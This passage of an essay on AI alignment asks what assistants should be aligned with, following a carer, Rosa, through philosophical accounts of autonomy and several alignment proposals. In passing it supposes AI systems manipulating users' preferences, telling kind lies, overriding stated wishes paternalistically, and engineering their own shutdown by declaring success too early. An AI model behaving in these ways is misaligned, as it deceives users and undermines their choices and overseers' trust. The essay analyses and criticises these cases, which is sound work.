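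Alignment researchers know this happens. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be adaptive, misinformed or harmful. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences by changing what they want. Rosa's assistant would do this if it gently talked her out of the job and then turned it down for her.

### What Rosa would want on reflection

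A common response in alignment theory is to look past what people say they want to what they would want after ideal reflection. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as the aim of a superintelligent AI.

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but there is a plain sense in which he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. In harder cases, the AI would have to predict what a person would want under four conditions:

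- If they knew more. Rosa may not know that the care home expects another place in March.
- If they thought faster, which includes thinking better. With another week's thought, Rosa might see that she could work from her father's house for the first year.
- If they were more the person they wish they were. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill a man called Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.
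- If they had "grown up farther together" with other people. The AI should predict someone who goes on living and arguing with others, and not someone who decides everything alone in a padded cell.

The word "coherent" refers to agreement across humanity. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and strong, settled wishes would count for more. A muddled preference held by 60% of people could therefore lose to a clear and strong one held by 10%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about. Yudkowsky was unsure whether these rules belonged in the starting design, which humanity's volition could rewrite or replace. The purpose was to stop programmers from locking in their own morality, which later generations might find as shocking as people now find racial segregation.

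Yudkowsky classifies extrapolations by "distance". At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the point. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance they couldn't understand the conclusion at all. Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend should rely only on short-distance extrapolations, because humans predict one another badly and are too eager to run other people's lives for their own good. If Fred still disagrees after hearing the argument, his friends should accept his decision. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to need different precautions, but Rosa's assistant, which knows her from a few months of conversation, is much more like the friend.

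Some recent writers on alignment keep the idealized target but drop parts of the scheme. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats the scheme as a precursor but doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) criticizes the scheme as "volitional all the way down", meaning that what idealized humanity would want is the only standard of correctness. If the AI concluded that idealized people would approve of a kind lie, it would lie. It might tell Rosa that her father had settled in well when he hadn't. The paper proposes honesty and lawfulness as limits that no volition, however idealized, can override. It also points out that people can check an AI's accuracy today, whereas working out what humanity would want requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation.

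### The trouble with ideal advisers

Moral philosophers had already developed a similar idea for individuals. In a review of an article by Connie Rosati, Norlin (1995) explains that on "full information" accounts, what is good for a person is roughly what they would want for themselves if they fully understood, both intellectually and imaginatively, their situation and the lives open to them. This better-informed self is their "ideal adviser". Peter Railton's version asks what the adviser would want the actual person to want. The distinction matters because a fully informed Rosa might want to work on a mathematical problem that the actual Rosa couldn't follow, which wouldn't give the actual Rosa a reason to buy the textbook.

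Rosati objects that a person's good must connect with what they care about. After vividly imagining forty years as a carer, forty years in the firm, and every other life Rosa could lead, the adviser may be so different from Rosa that Rosa would have no more reason to trust her than to trust a well-read stranger.

Carlsmith's best guess about ethics had been that people should value whatever an idealized version of them would value, but he now doubts that this gives anyone an authoritative standard. Information helps Fred because he already wants the diamond, but if Rosa hasn't decided how to weigh her father against her career, information doesn't settle that for her. The idealizing procedure therefore also has to resolve her conflicts, and someone has to decide how.

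Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist could regard this change as brainwashing before reading the novel, but would regard it as an insight afterward. More facts can't settle whether the ideal adviser should read the novel. The order of experiences may matter too. Rosa might end up with different values depending on whether she first met a woman who regretted leaving her parents or one who regretted staying.

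Rosa could choose the procedure herself, but she may be torn or mistaken about how to reflect. Asking which procedure her idealized self would approve of is circular. That test is also too easy to pass, because thorough brainwashing would leave its victim approving of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith concedes that different idealized selves might still agree about much. Almost every version of Rosa would presumably want her father to be safe, even if they disagreed about the job. Carlsmith recommends treating these selves as advisers whose authority the actual person can accept or refuse. That seems right, but it makes the idealized selves less useful to an AI meant to find out what Rosa really wants without leaving the decision to her.

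### Accounts of autonomy

Theories of autonomy address this question by considering the person's actual life. A person is autonomous when they act on motives and values that are their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, early feminist writers distrusted the idea because it seemed to celebrate a self-made man who needed nobody. Others later developed accounts of relational autonomy, which hold that social relations help produce, or partly make up, a person's ability to govern their own life.

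These accounts disagree about two cases. The philosopher Thomas Hill describes a Deferential Wife who buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his job. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She does all this willingly. In the other case, which the social theorist Jon Elster uses to explain adaptive preferences, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Without noticing, he has dropped a desire that was unpleasant to keep, though he has learned nothing new about the grapes.

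On procedural accounts, a preference is a person's own if they have reflected on it in the right way, whatever the preference is for. Harry Frankfurt holds that a desire is a person's own if they identify with it wholeheartedly. The wife seems to do so, and the fox may too. But a hypnotist could implant both a desire and the wholehearted approval of it, so other procedural theorists also consider how the desire arose. For John Christman, a desire is not a person's own if they would feel alienated from it after reflecting on its origins. A fox who saw why he had stopped wanting the grapes might well feel alienated from that preference, in which case it would not be his own.

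Marilyn Friedman argues that a choice is autonomous if it fits what the person, on reflection, really cares about. Even a woman who stays with an abusive husband can choose this autonomously, if her religious beliefs about marriage are among her deepest commitments. Friedman adds that reflection under such pressure is less reliable, and that this woman is less autonomous than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

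Weakly substantive accounts also require a certain attitude towards oneself. Paul Benson describes a passionate, excitable woman whose husband, a doctor she trusts, treats her temperament as a sign of mental illness. She can still reason well, but she loses the sense that she is fit to answer for what she does, and Benson concludes that she lacks autonomy. The Deferential Wife may have lost the same sense. The fox fails this requirement only if he gave up on the grapes because he thought himself unworthy of them.

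Strongly substantive accounts rule out some preferences because of their content. Hill thinks the wife makes a moral mistake by failing to respect herself as an equal, and Natalie Stoljar also defended a substantive account in her early work. These accounts do not rule out the fox's dislike of grapes, since it is not servile. The standard criticism is that they confuse governing oneself with governing oneself well.

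Philosophers also disagree about the role of social conditions in autonomy. On causal accounts, parents, friends and institutions help or hinder the development of the capacities that autonomy requires. On constitutive accounts, certain relations or conditions are part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana's constitutive account requires that people have real power over the central matters of their lives. She says the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". Two women with identical minds could therefore differ in autonomy because only one of them could afford to leave. Oshana's account also implies that a released prisoner who would rather go back to prison is autonomous. Stoljar later argued that autonomy requires being able to break oppressive norms without loss.

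Andrea Westlund combines elements of both approaches. In her view, autonomous people hold themselves answerable for their commitments and respond when others question them. They don't need to want any particular thing or live in a just society.

If Rosa's assistant tried to apply these theories to her claim that she never wanted the job, it would need to know very different things about her:

| Whose account | What the assistant would need to know |
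|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether she is wholehearted about not wanting the job, or still torn |
| Friedman | Whether, on reflection, turning it down fits what she cares about most |
| Christman | Whether she would feel alienated from the preference if she saw how it arose |
| Benson | Whether she thinks herself fit to make this decision and answer for it |
| Hill, the early Stoljar | Whether she thinks her own plans matter less than her brothers' |
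| Oshana, the later Stoljar | Whether she has the money, help and freedom from reprisals to take the job |
| Westlund | Whether she would respond, with reasons of her own, to someone who questioned her |

Rosa could easily pass Frankfurt's test and fail Oshana's. Her history also matters because she wanted the job for years, so she and the assistant can compare that earlier preference with the new one. Many people with adaptive preferences have no earlier preference to compare. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought her husband's abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. Someone who has always believed this hasn't turned away from a better life, because she never expected one.

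### Reflection can start in the wrong place

More reflection may not settle such cases, because people reflect with the values they already have. Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her studies and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She believes that her appearance determines her worth. If she learned how the fashion industry had taught her this, she might not mind, because she would judge the industry's influence by the standard it had given her.

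The philosopher Susan Babbitt goes further, arguing that the Deferential Wife would still choose deference even with full information, good reasoning and a vivid imagination, because being inferior to men is part of who she takes herself to be. Babbitt thinks she would need something like a conversion to choose otherwise. The wife is imaginary, and many real people change their minds when they learn of other ways to live. But the example shows that an ideal adviser might inherit the servility that made people doubt the wife's preferences.

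Yudkowsky's third condition has the same weakness. Rosa may wish she were a more devoted daughter because everyone around her expects daughters to be devoted. An AI that made her more the person she wishes she were would strengthen the pressure whose effects it was supposed to remove. His fourth condition might help, since she would also encounter other people's criticisms. He also suggests that the process could leave out some social influences, such as trash television, but then someone or something must judge which ones.

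The outcome of Rosa's reflection depends a lot on whom she reflects with. Her brothers will probably talk about duty, while in a carers' group she may hear from women who took the job and visited every weekend. Diana Meyers, another procedural theorist, describes education programmes about female genital cutting that asked women to explore their feelings about sexuality and to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. Meyers thinks such programmes strengthen autonomy by exercising imagination and introspection without telling the women what to conclude, but the organizers still chose what the women would imagine.

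People may increasingly have such conversations with an AI. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses language models to help people reflect on their values and put them into words. It cites research in which people gave more stable answers when prompted to consider trade-offs. Stable answers are useful, but stability doesn't show that an answer is a person's own, since the student's belief about her looks is also stable. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) argue that preferences arise through a person's relationships, and that an assistant acting for someone also shapes the setting in which they act. Rosa's assistant, for example, affects her reflection when it chooses whether to ask first about her father's fears or her old ambitions.

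A person's approval afterwards can't show that an influence on them was fair. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a hypothetical assistant that leads Alice from eating healthy food to eating junk food without guilt. Alice endorses the change afterwards, though she would have found it horrifying beforehand.

### Khader's case against constitutive accounts

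Oshana's test avoids these problems because it is based on Rosa's circumstances. It would also be the easiest for an AI to apply, since bank balances and waiting lists are easier to check than commitments. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that tests of this kind harm the people they are meant to help. She objects to constitutive accounts on which autonomy requires better social conditions than oppressed people have. She does not dispute that relationships help people become autonomous.

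Khader observes that feminists' intuitions about the hard cases conflict, and asks instead what feminists need the concept of autonomy to do. They want it both to describe a kind of character that helps people resist oppression and to limit paternalism, which overrides people's choices for their own good.

Khader's main example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, maintains a certain body shape, wears expensive clothes, and asserts herself only indirectly. As a result, colleagues see her as competent rather than hostile, and she gets better cases and promotions. Her career would suffer if she stopped, but continuing may reinforce the expectation that women of colour must do all this. Khader calls such choices tragic because Lydia can protect her own well-being or oppose her group's subordination, but can't easily do both.

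Suppose a constitutive account requires Lydia to use the opportunities that count as valuable in her own society, including professional success. She ought then to go on straightening her hair and keeping quiet, and her compliance would count as a model of the character that was supposed to help women resist. Suppose instead that the account requires the standing of an equal, as Oshana's does. To act autonomously, Lydia would have to behave as if she already had that standing, and she would suffer for it. In a harsher case, a woman who reported sexual harassment as if nobody would retaliate could lose her job. Her sacrifice might not even weaken the norm, since changing norms usually takes collective action.

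Someone could reply that resisting injustice sometimes demands sacrifice, but Khader answers that demanding it puts an unfair share of the burden on the victims. A defender of Oshana could also say that her account only describes autonomy and doesn't tell Lydia to do anything. Khader agrees that an account which only lists opportunities gives no instructions, but then it can't serve as an ideal of character. So this part of her case matters only to people who want autonomy to be such an ideal.

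Her argument about paternalism applies more widely. If a just social position is part of autonomy, oppressed people are less autonomous by definition. Suppose a wealthy woman with nobody to look after said, in Rosa's exact words, that she never wanted a job. An assistant that used Oshana's test to decide whose word to trust would believe her and second-guess Rosa. Using the test this way would give people who already have little say over their lives even less.

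Constitutive accounts also weaken the usual objection to coercion, which is that it violates autonomy. If Rosa lacks autonomy because she lacks options, forcing a new option on her might seem to make her more autonomous. Oshana accepts that strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes necessary. Stoljar replies that her view only calls for giving people opportunities, not for making people use them. Khader points out that coercion is sometimes the best way to provide an opportunity. For example, compulsory vaccination gives everyone the chance to avoid rubella. The philosopher Clare Chambers has used the same reasoning to argue for banning breast implants, so that nobody has to meet the expectation of having large breasts.

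The third danger is that constitutive accounts can hide losses. Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy doing her hair, and a reform takes the practice away while opening up better careers for women. If opportunities and self-government are parts of the same good, the new careers seem to make up for the loss, and her complaint gets overlooked. Khader wants the people who design the reform to notice Lydia's loss, though she isn't saying that the reform would be wrong.

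Catriona Mackenzie tries to prevent this by dividing autonomy into self-determination (which includes opportunities), self-governance (which concerns skills) and self-authorization (the sense of having the authority to decide). Khader replies that this division helps only if self-governance takes priority when the three conflict, and that giving it priority amounts to admitting that it is the core of autonomy. She also imagines a girl whom sexism has kept out of an advanced maths class, but who ends up in it by mistaking the room number. Accounts that mix inner capacities with outer opportunities imply, oddly, that she has exercised her autonomy.

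Oshana responds that bad conditions reduce people's autonomy, and that describing this with a concept does nothing to them. *Defending Relational Autonomy* (Humphries 2025) addresses the common charge that accounts like Oshana's are especially prone to paternalism. Some philosophers also deny that calling a choice non-autonomous is disrespectful in itself. Khader's argument is mostly about the effects of using a concept, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks a theory of autonomy should only describe what autonomy is. It has more force when someone is designing a system that will apply the concept to millions of people. A designer can also describe everything that matters about Rosa's circumstances without the concept of autonomy, by saying that she has too few options, that this is bad for her, and that she needs more.

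### Good reasons for a constrained choice

Khader draws on the philosopher Uma Narayan's point that women can have "real stakes" in arrangements that oppress them. Narayan discusses women in an Indian Sufi community who live in seclusion at home and wear the veil in public. They know this limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men. They also value the propriety and standing it gives them, and their families earn money from a shrine whose appeal depends partly on the women's visible purity. A reformer who closed the shrine could leave them worse off. The women can describe both the costs and the benefits, so they haven't fooled themselves like the fox with the sour grapes.

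Rosa may also have something to lose. Perhaps she lives in her father's house and will need her brothers' goodwill when he dies. Saying that she never wanted the job could end a painful argument and let her live with a decision she can't change. She might know that it isn't quite true. An assistant that diagnosed an adaptive preference would have misunderstood her, and pressing her to be honest with herself might take away something she was using to cope.

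Narayan would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without literal coercion by others. By contrast, *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing human-like AI, concludes that "surface consent" is not evidence of autonomy where domestic violence, cultural pressure or deprivation has narrowed a user's options, and that disclosing risks to the user is therefore not enough. The worry is reasonable when an abuser may be reading the messages, but Khader's argument counts against applying the rule to everyone under cultural pressure or in poverty. A constrained choice is still evidence of which option the person thinks best, and they often know the dangers better than an outsider does.

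### Answering for a choice

Westlund's account counts some constrained choices as autonomous, but not all. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate role, only one of whom is ready to listen to critics and respond. On Westlund's account that woman is autonomous, even if the critics never convince her, and the other is not. The Deferential Wife would probably not count as autonomous either, because she would answer critics only with her husband's reasons. In a later reply to critics, Westlund explains that autonomous people hold themselves to a demand for justification, as potential members of a "deliberative dyad", or pair. Khader exempts this account from her criticism because it requires a disposition, not actual listeners. If it required listeners, isolated and silenced people would again count as less autonomous.

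In *Answerability*, a 2018 chapter, Stoljar argues that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but is not enough for autonomy. The student who worries about her looks, for example, might defend her beauty treatments fluently and with complete confidence, yet still not be autonomous in choosing them.

Westlund speaks of legitimate demands for justification, but when an AI asks Rosa for one, she may reasonably think that a company's software has no standing to do so. She may also be tired or bad at explaining herself. If she says "I don't want to discuss it", her refusal is therefore very weak evidence about whether the preference is hers. The account works better as a reason to let people respond than as a test of whether their preferences are their own.

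### Should the assistant turn the job down?

The assistant can't tell with any confidence whether Rosa's preference is adaptive. Suppose 100 people say they never wanted a job that has just moved out of reach, and 20 of them have adaptive preferences, like the fox. The assistant correctly suspects 16 of those 20 but also wrongly suspects 16 of the other 80, so half of its suspicions are mistaken. If it acted against the wishes of everyone it suspected, it would override 16 people who meant what they said, whereas a question would take each of them a few seconds to answer.

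So the assistant has good reason to ask Rosa about her request, but little reason to refuse it. It could tell her that the care home expects a place in March and ask whether she would like to find out if the firm will wait. If, like the fox, she stopped wanting something because it seemed out of reach, this news could revive her old preference. If she says no, the assistant should send the refusal. Yudkowsky's rule for friends and Khader's defence of oppressed people's judgement both support this, although they start from very different concerns. The case changes if Rosa has misunderstood the offer, or if there are signs that one of her brothers is dictating the message. Either would give the assistant a specific reason to doubt that the request is really hers, but her being poor or a daughter does not.

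Asking can itself become pressure. *Situating Vulnerability* describes influence that people don't resist because it feels like care, such as a warm recommendation repeated until it seems like the user's own idea. An assistant that kindly raised the job again every evening might get Rosa to accept it, but it would then have replaced one preference of doubtful origin with another.

The assistant can also do what Rosa asks without taking her words as a record of what she values. Turning down one job for her is a much smaller step than concluding that she doesn't care about her career and no longer telling her about openings. A developer who trained new models on thousands of requests like hers would face the same choice. If the developer read them as evidence that carers don't want jobs, later assistants might stop mentioning jobs to carers, who would then have even fewer chances to say that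 they wanted one.

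## What could AI be aligned with instead of preferences?

If developers can't treat people's requests and choices as a record of their values, they need another target for training AI systems. Recent proposals include the standards of a job, terms that people with different aims would accept, a fuller description of what people value, and good care. Some of these proposals drop the idealized agent, while others keep it but change what it maximizes.

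### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an AI system to meet the standards of the role it fills. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. They leave the exact standards for society to settle, but they suggest some. A good assistant accepts that it may be wrong about what someone wants, and doesn't assume that their wishes in one setting carry over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It can put their deeper values ahead of a passing request, and it lets those values change without steering them. It also respects other people, so it would refuse to help a user hurt someone, and might try to calm the user down.

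Rosa's assistant could meet these standards without assigning a utility to staying with her father. It would explain what each option involves and leave the decision to her, whether or not she could rank the two lives. A good assistant asks before turning down a job on someone's behalf because the decision belongs to that person. The AI in an assistance game asks to find out what the person wants, so it may stop asking once it is sure.

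Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train AI towards role standards but describe the work misleadingly. Developers usually ask raters which of two responses is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one they would like to receive, so the raters' answers are evidence about a standard. A developer could write the standards down and train the model to meet them. The assistant would still need to learn what each user wants, which is a separate task from learning how to help.

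Replacing preferences as the target of alignment doesn't by itself change how a model is trained. If a developer fits a reward function to judgements of helpfulness, training still pushes the model to maximize one number, and a rater torn between a kind answer and a frank one still has to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks. For broader ones, they suggest preferential gaps or explicit reasoning about norms, both of which need much more research. They support their case with argument and this reinterpretation of current practice, not with a trial of an assistant built their way.

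### Agreement instead of a sum

If the standards come from society, someone has to combine the views of people who disagree. The best-known argument for adding up their preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the AI does too, and that everyone agrees about how likely things are. Suppose also that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone else does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

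U(x) = w₁·U₁(x) + w₂·U₂(x) + …

The theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person's preferences should get, and it covers only people with complete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that no planner could compute the best option for all of humanity, and that no developer able to build such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. Adding up preferences can also overlook an individual's claims. Most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but a copyright holder may have a claim that deserves a veto, no matter how many people want the stories.

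They favour contractualism, the view that people should live by principles they could all accept despite their different aims. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, adapt this view to AI systems with limited time and computing power. One way they define the ideal agreement comes from the mathematician John Nash. It is the arrangement x with the largest product of gains,

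Δu₁(x) · Δu₂(x) · …,

where each Δu is how much better off one person is than with no agreement.

Suppose Rosa and her brother are arguing about their father's savings. Compared with carrying on as now, Rosa would gain 6 units of utility from a live-in carer and her brother would gain 1. A part-time carer would leave more to inherit, and each of them would gain 3. The live-in carer has the higher sum, 7 to 6, but the part-time carer has the higher product, 9 to 6. Doubling all the brother's numbers changes nothing about him, but it gives the part-time carer the higher sum, 9 to 8. The part-time carer still has the higher product, 18 to 12. Using the product therefore avoids a standard problem with adding utilities, because nobody has to know how Rosa's scale compares with her brother's.

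The weakness of bargaining is that the outcome depends on what happens without an agreement. Here, Rosa would go on doing all the work, so her brother could reject any plan that took up one of his weekends each month. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that bargaining may have to start from a fair position, or that the terms may have to be justified by reasons nobody could reasonably reject. Either condition would let Rosa object to the present arrangement, but someone would have to decide what is fair before the bargaining begins. Their father, whose savings these are, can't bargain. The assistant could include his gain as a third factor, but somebody else would have to estimate it.

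Since ideal agreements are slow to work out, Levine and colleagues want an AI to choose between cheaper and costlier methods. It could apply a rule that people settled earlier, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, simulate a negotiation, or bring real people together. It would pick the method m with the highest value of

E[Δu₁(xₘ) · Δu₂(xₘ) · … − C(m, xₘ)],

where xₘ is the arrangement that the method produces and C is its cost. Subtracting a cost brings back the problem of scales. If a rule gives the family a product of 6 at a cost of 1, and a simulated negotiation gives 9 at a cost of 5, the rule wins by 5 to 4. With the brother's numbers doubled, the negotiation wins by 13 to 11.

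The approach is attractive because an AI could understand what a rule is for. If a town bans noise after 10 pm but every affected neighbour has agreed to a New Year's Eve party, the AI could see that the ban has no purpose that night.

Levine and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini on 240 stories in which an AI agent considers breaking a rule, for instance by opening a coworker's protected file when it can't reach the coworker. In half of the stories, breaking the rule does serious harm and helps only the rule-breaker. In the other half, it does little harm and helps everyone. Models told to follow rules did badly on the stories where breaking the rule helps everyone. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the most text. Models told to choose a method first fell between the two in accuracy and in how much they wrote.

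These results show that the models can follow instructions about how to reason, but they are weak evidence that the reasoning is right. Levine and colleagues used mutual benefit to decide which answers were correct, and in the negotiation prompt they told the models to seek mutual benefit and ignore prior assumptions about rights. A real agent would also have to guess how much harm it might do, and if it assumed consent too readily, it would open files it should leave alone.

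### Values with their reasons attached

Edelman and colleagues think the problem is how developers represent values. Preferences leave out reasons, and plain text can be interpreted in too many ways. An AI told to be helpful, for example, could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, explain the ideas, or refuse. They propose a thick model of value, which limits what counts as a value, much as grammar limits what counts as a sentence without deciding what anyone says. Such a model might include only things people care about for their own sake, which would exclude getting rich. It might also require that a norm come from a community's actual practice, or that a new value correct a mistake in an old one.

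Their main example is a method by Klingefjord and colleagues, which treats a value as what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. In one exercise, people considered how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. Some first gave answers such as telling her not to do it because of what the Bible says. After talking with a language model, they named things to pay attention to, such as whether she could speak to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged which values made someone wiser in a given situation. Their judgements formed a "moral graph" showing which values people found wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

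In Rosa's case, this method could distinguish between the two ideas of loyalty that lead to the same utility for staying with her father. It therefore answers the objection that a utility function discards reasons.

The 89% figure shows that people can accept a procedure whose outcome goes partly against them. It doesn't show that a model trained on the graph would behave well, because the method didn't include producing ChatGPT's answers. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also leave open how a system should choose once it has represented someone's values. It could maximize a score built from the graph or follow norms derived from it.

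### Care as a duty of institutions

*6-Pack of Care*, by Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and Oxford researcher Caroline Green, starts from the organizations around an AI system. It builds on the four phases of care that Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto described in 1990: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work competently, and seeing how the other person responds. Tang and Green turn these into a repeating cycle of attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. They add solidarity, which extends the cycle across organizations, and symbiosis, which keeps each system local and temporary.

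They have in mind small systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off, and they call each one a Kami, after the local spirits of Japan's Shinto religion. They call a principle "decoration" unless it changes who can object, who must answer, what people log, or what happens after a failure. A care home that applied this standard would let night carers challenge the alarm records and would name a manager who had to reply. Giving the people closest to a problem the power to correct the system responds to the criticism that the idealized agent reasons from no particular standpoint.

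Their main example comes from Taiwan, where fake videos of celebrities were advertising investment scams. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Tang recounts how the government sent 200,000 random text messages in 2024 asking what to do. A group of 447 people who mirrored the population in age, education, region and occupation then discussed the problem online in groups of ten. According to Tang's account for the AI Now Institute, they met in March, draft laws appeared in May, and parliament had passed them all by July. Tang reports that the ads were gone by 2025.

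This is good evidence that ordinary people can help make AI policy quickly. It is much weaker evidence about aligning AI, because the result was a set of laws for advertisers and platforms, and nobody trained a model on it. The claim that the ads disappeared comes from Tang, who was the minister responsible. Civic AI, the project's website, also cites a Reuters investigation that found Meta had redirected the ads to nearby places without such laws.

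Tang suggests training models with reinforcement learning from community feedback, which rewards answers that people with opposing views find reasonable. The social network X chooses its Community Notes in a similar way, showing a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. But a model trained this way would still maximize a reward.

The project also argues for specialist systems, partly on the basis of the "no free lunch" theorem that no algorithm is best at every kind of problem. This is a poor argument because the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern to learn, so it has little bearing on the tasks people actually have. The better reason is that a small system with few powers can do less damage. But as Civic AI concedes, people can still use a specialist system for bad ends.

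Tang and Green say that their approach complements other alignment work and "does not solve the control problem from inside a frontier model". The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* calls the approach an invitation rather than a finished framework.

### Obligations nobody chose

A different objection to preferences is that some duties come from a relationship, whatever the people in it would choose. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) write in *Alignment Is Not Enough* that "relational obligations are not preferences". In their view, a preference is something a user would choose if asked, while a company can create an obligation by how it designs a product, without anyone choosing that obligation.

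Replika, an AI companion app, illustrates the difference. It remembers past conversations, mirrors the user's mood and rewards frequent visits. About half of its users made the companion a romantic partner. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, the company removed romantic features without warning. Users described grief and rejection, and the share of mental health posts on a Replika forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. A rater comparing single replies could have found nothing wrong with any of them, because the harm came from months of attachment followed by a sudden change.

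Pasandi and Pasandi's Relate framework sorts products into four tiers. A search engine is a plain tool and creates no special duties. A recommendation system adapts to its users, so they should be told how it does this. If users form emotional bonds with a product, its designers should be accountable for the effects. The makers of a companion like Replika should also protect vulnerable people and prepare users before changing its personality. A company would assess a product before release by asking, for example, whether it simulates empathy and whether lonely people are likely to use it. If Rosa had confided in her assistant every night for two years, its maker should do more than notify her that the old version was ending.

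This answers the feminist complaint that the idealized agent has no relationships, but Pasandi and Pasandi go too far in concluding that optimizing preferences cannot represent such obligations at all. A utility function over complete histories could give a low score to any history in which a company encourages dependence and then abandons the user. Current training lacks data about whole relationships, since raters mostly judge one reply at a time.

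Much of Relate also concerns whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. That is a separate question, because Replika's maker could owe its users a warning even if nobody owed the chatbot anything. Its evidence is mainly three cases that went wrong, and the framework includes no method for training a model. It is best understood as a way to judge products and the companies that make them.

### A mother's instincts

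In 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. He worries that AI will become much more intelligent than people, and the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He acknowledged that he didn't know how to build such instincts.

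Hinton's proposal has an advantage over rules. An AI that cared about people as a loving mother cares about her child would look after them even when nobody was checking, whereas one that only followed rules might neglect them. It would also have a reason to build successors that cared. The proposal is compatible with the idealized agent, since people's welfare could carry a very large weight in the agent's utility function.

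However, people would want more control over AI than a baby has over its mother. A baby can make its mother come by crying, but she decides what it eats and when it sleeps. An AI with a mother's attitude might keep Rosa safe and make every important decision for her. Unlike a baby, who has few settled preferences to override, Rosa has a career, a conscience and views about how to live.

Good parents also aim to make themselves less necessary, like the carer in Kleiman-Weiner's model. But people wouldn't grow up to match a superintelligent AI, so the inequality would be permanent. The comparison also leaves out the relatives, neighbours and courts that can step in when a mother neglects or smothers a child. There might be nobody who could step in with a far more powerful AI. And mothers favour their own children, so millions of AI systems devoted to different people could end up fighting each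 other on those people's behalf.

The simulation of one agent giving another water suggests that developers would also need a training signal that tracks how people are doing. They would have to decide whether it should measure what people want, how healthy they are, or how independent they are, because the word "maternal" doesn't specify which.

Tang and Green take nearly the opposite approach. According to Civic AI, the 6-Pack "does not ask AI to feel care". To critics who object that care belongs between a nurse and a patient or a parent and a child, Civic AI replies that care's supposed weaknesses make good design limits. A carer's narrow focus becomes a limit on what a system may do, and self-effacement becomes acceptance of shutdown. Civic AI admits that these limits can turn into insularity and passivity. Feminists have criticized the self-effacement in the ideal of the devoted mother,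 but the objection is weaker for a machine that has no life of its own to sacrifice.

In the project's account, such a system even treats its own shutdown as success, because it means the community no longer needs the system. That is risky if the system acts on it, since an AI that preferred shutdown would have a reason to bring it about, perhaps by declaring too early that everyone was well.

### Who decides which norms count?

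LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. If a police force uses past arrests to predict crime, for example, residents of heavily policed areas have the most at stake and the least chance to correct the predictions. A system can have a precise objective and behave transparently, and still serve one group while harming another.

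Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone affected negotiate the norms an AI follows. They suggest handling disagreement by asking what people would agree to, or by letting each group run its own system if it does little harm to others. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when one group's system does harm outsiders, but they expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. That seems right for basic safety rules. A hypothetical agreement is less reassuring, because whoever simulates it decides what the absent people would say.

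Tang and Green would choose real people by lot and look for proposals that win support across camps. Civic AI reports that in Taiwan's debate on same-sex marriage, one side was arguing about a couple's right to wed and the other about the kinship that marriage creates between families. Discussion revealed the option of a law that let couples marry without requiring kinship between their families. A vote on the original positions would probably have hidden this option.

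A lottery still misses some people. Someone who can't leave a man with dementia alone will find it hard to spend a day in an online assembly, and balancing participants by age and occupation won't necessarily correct for this. Civic AI also excludes some matters from deliberation, including basic rights and established facts. It openly acknowledges that these are normative choices, but the designers still settle part of the answer before anyone else takes part. The project also acknowledges that it remains open who decides how large a "local" community is, and who can overrule it.

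### Telling care from manipulation

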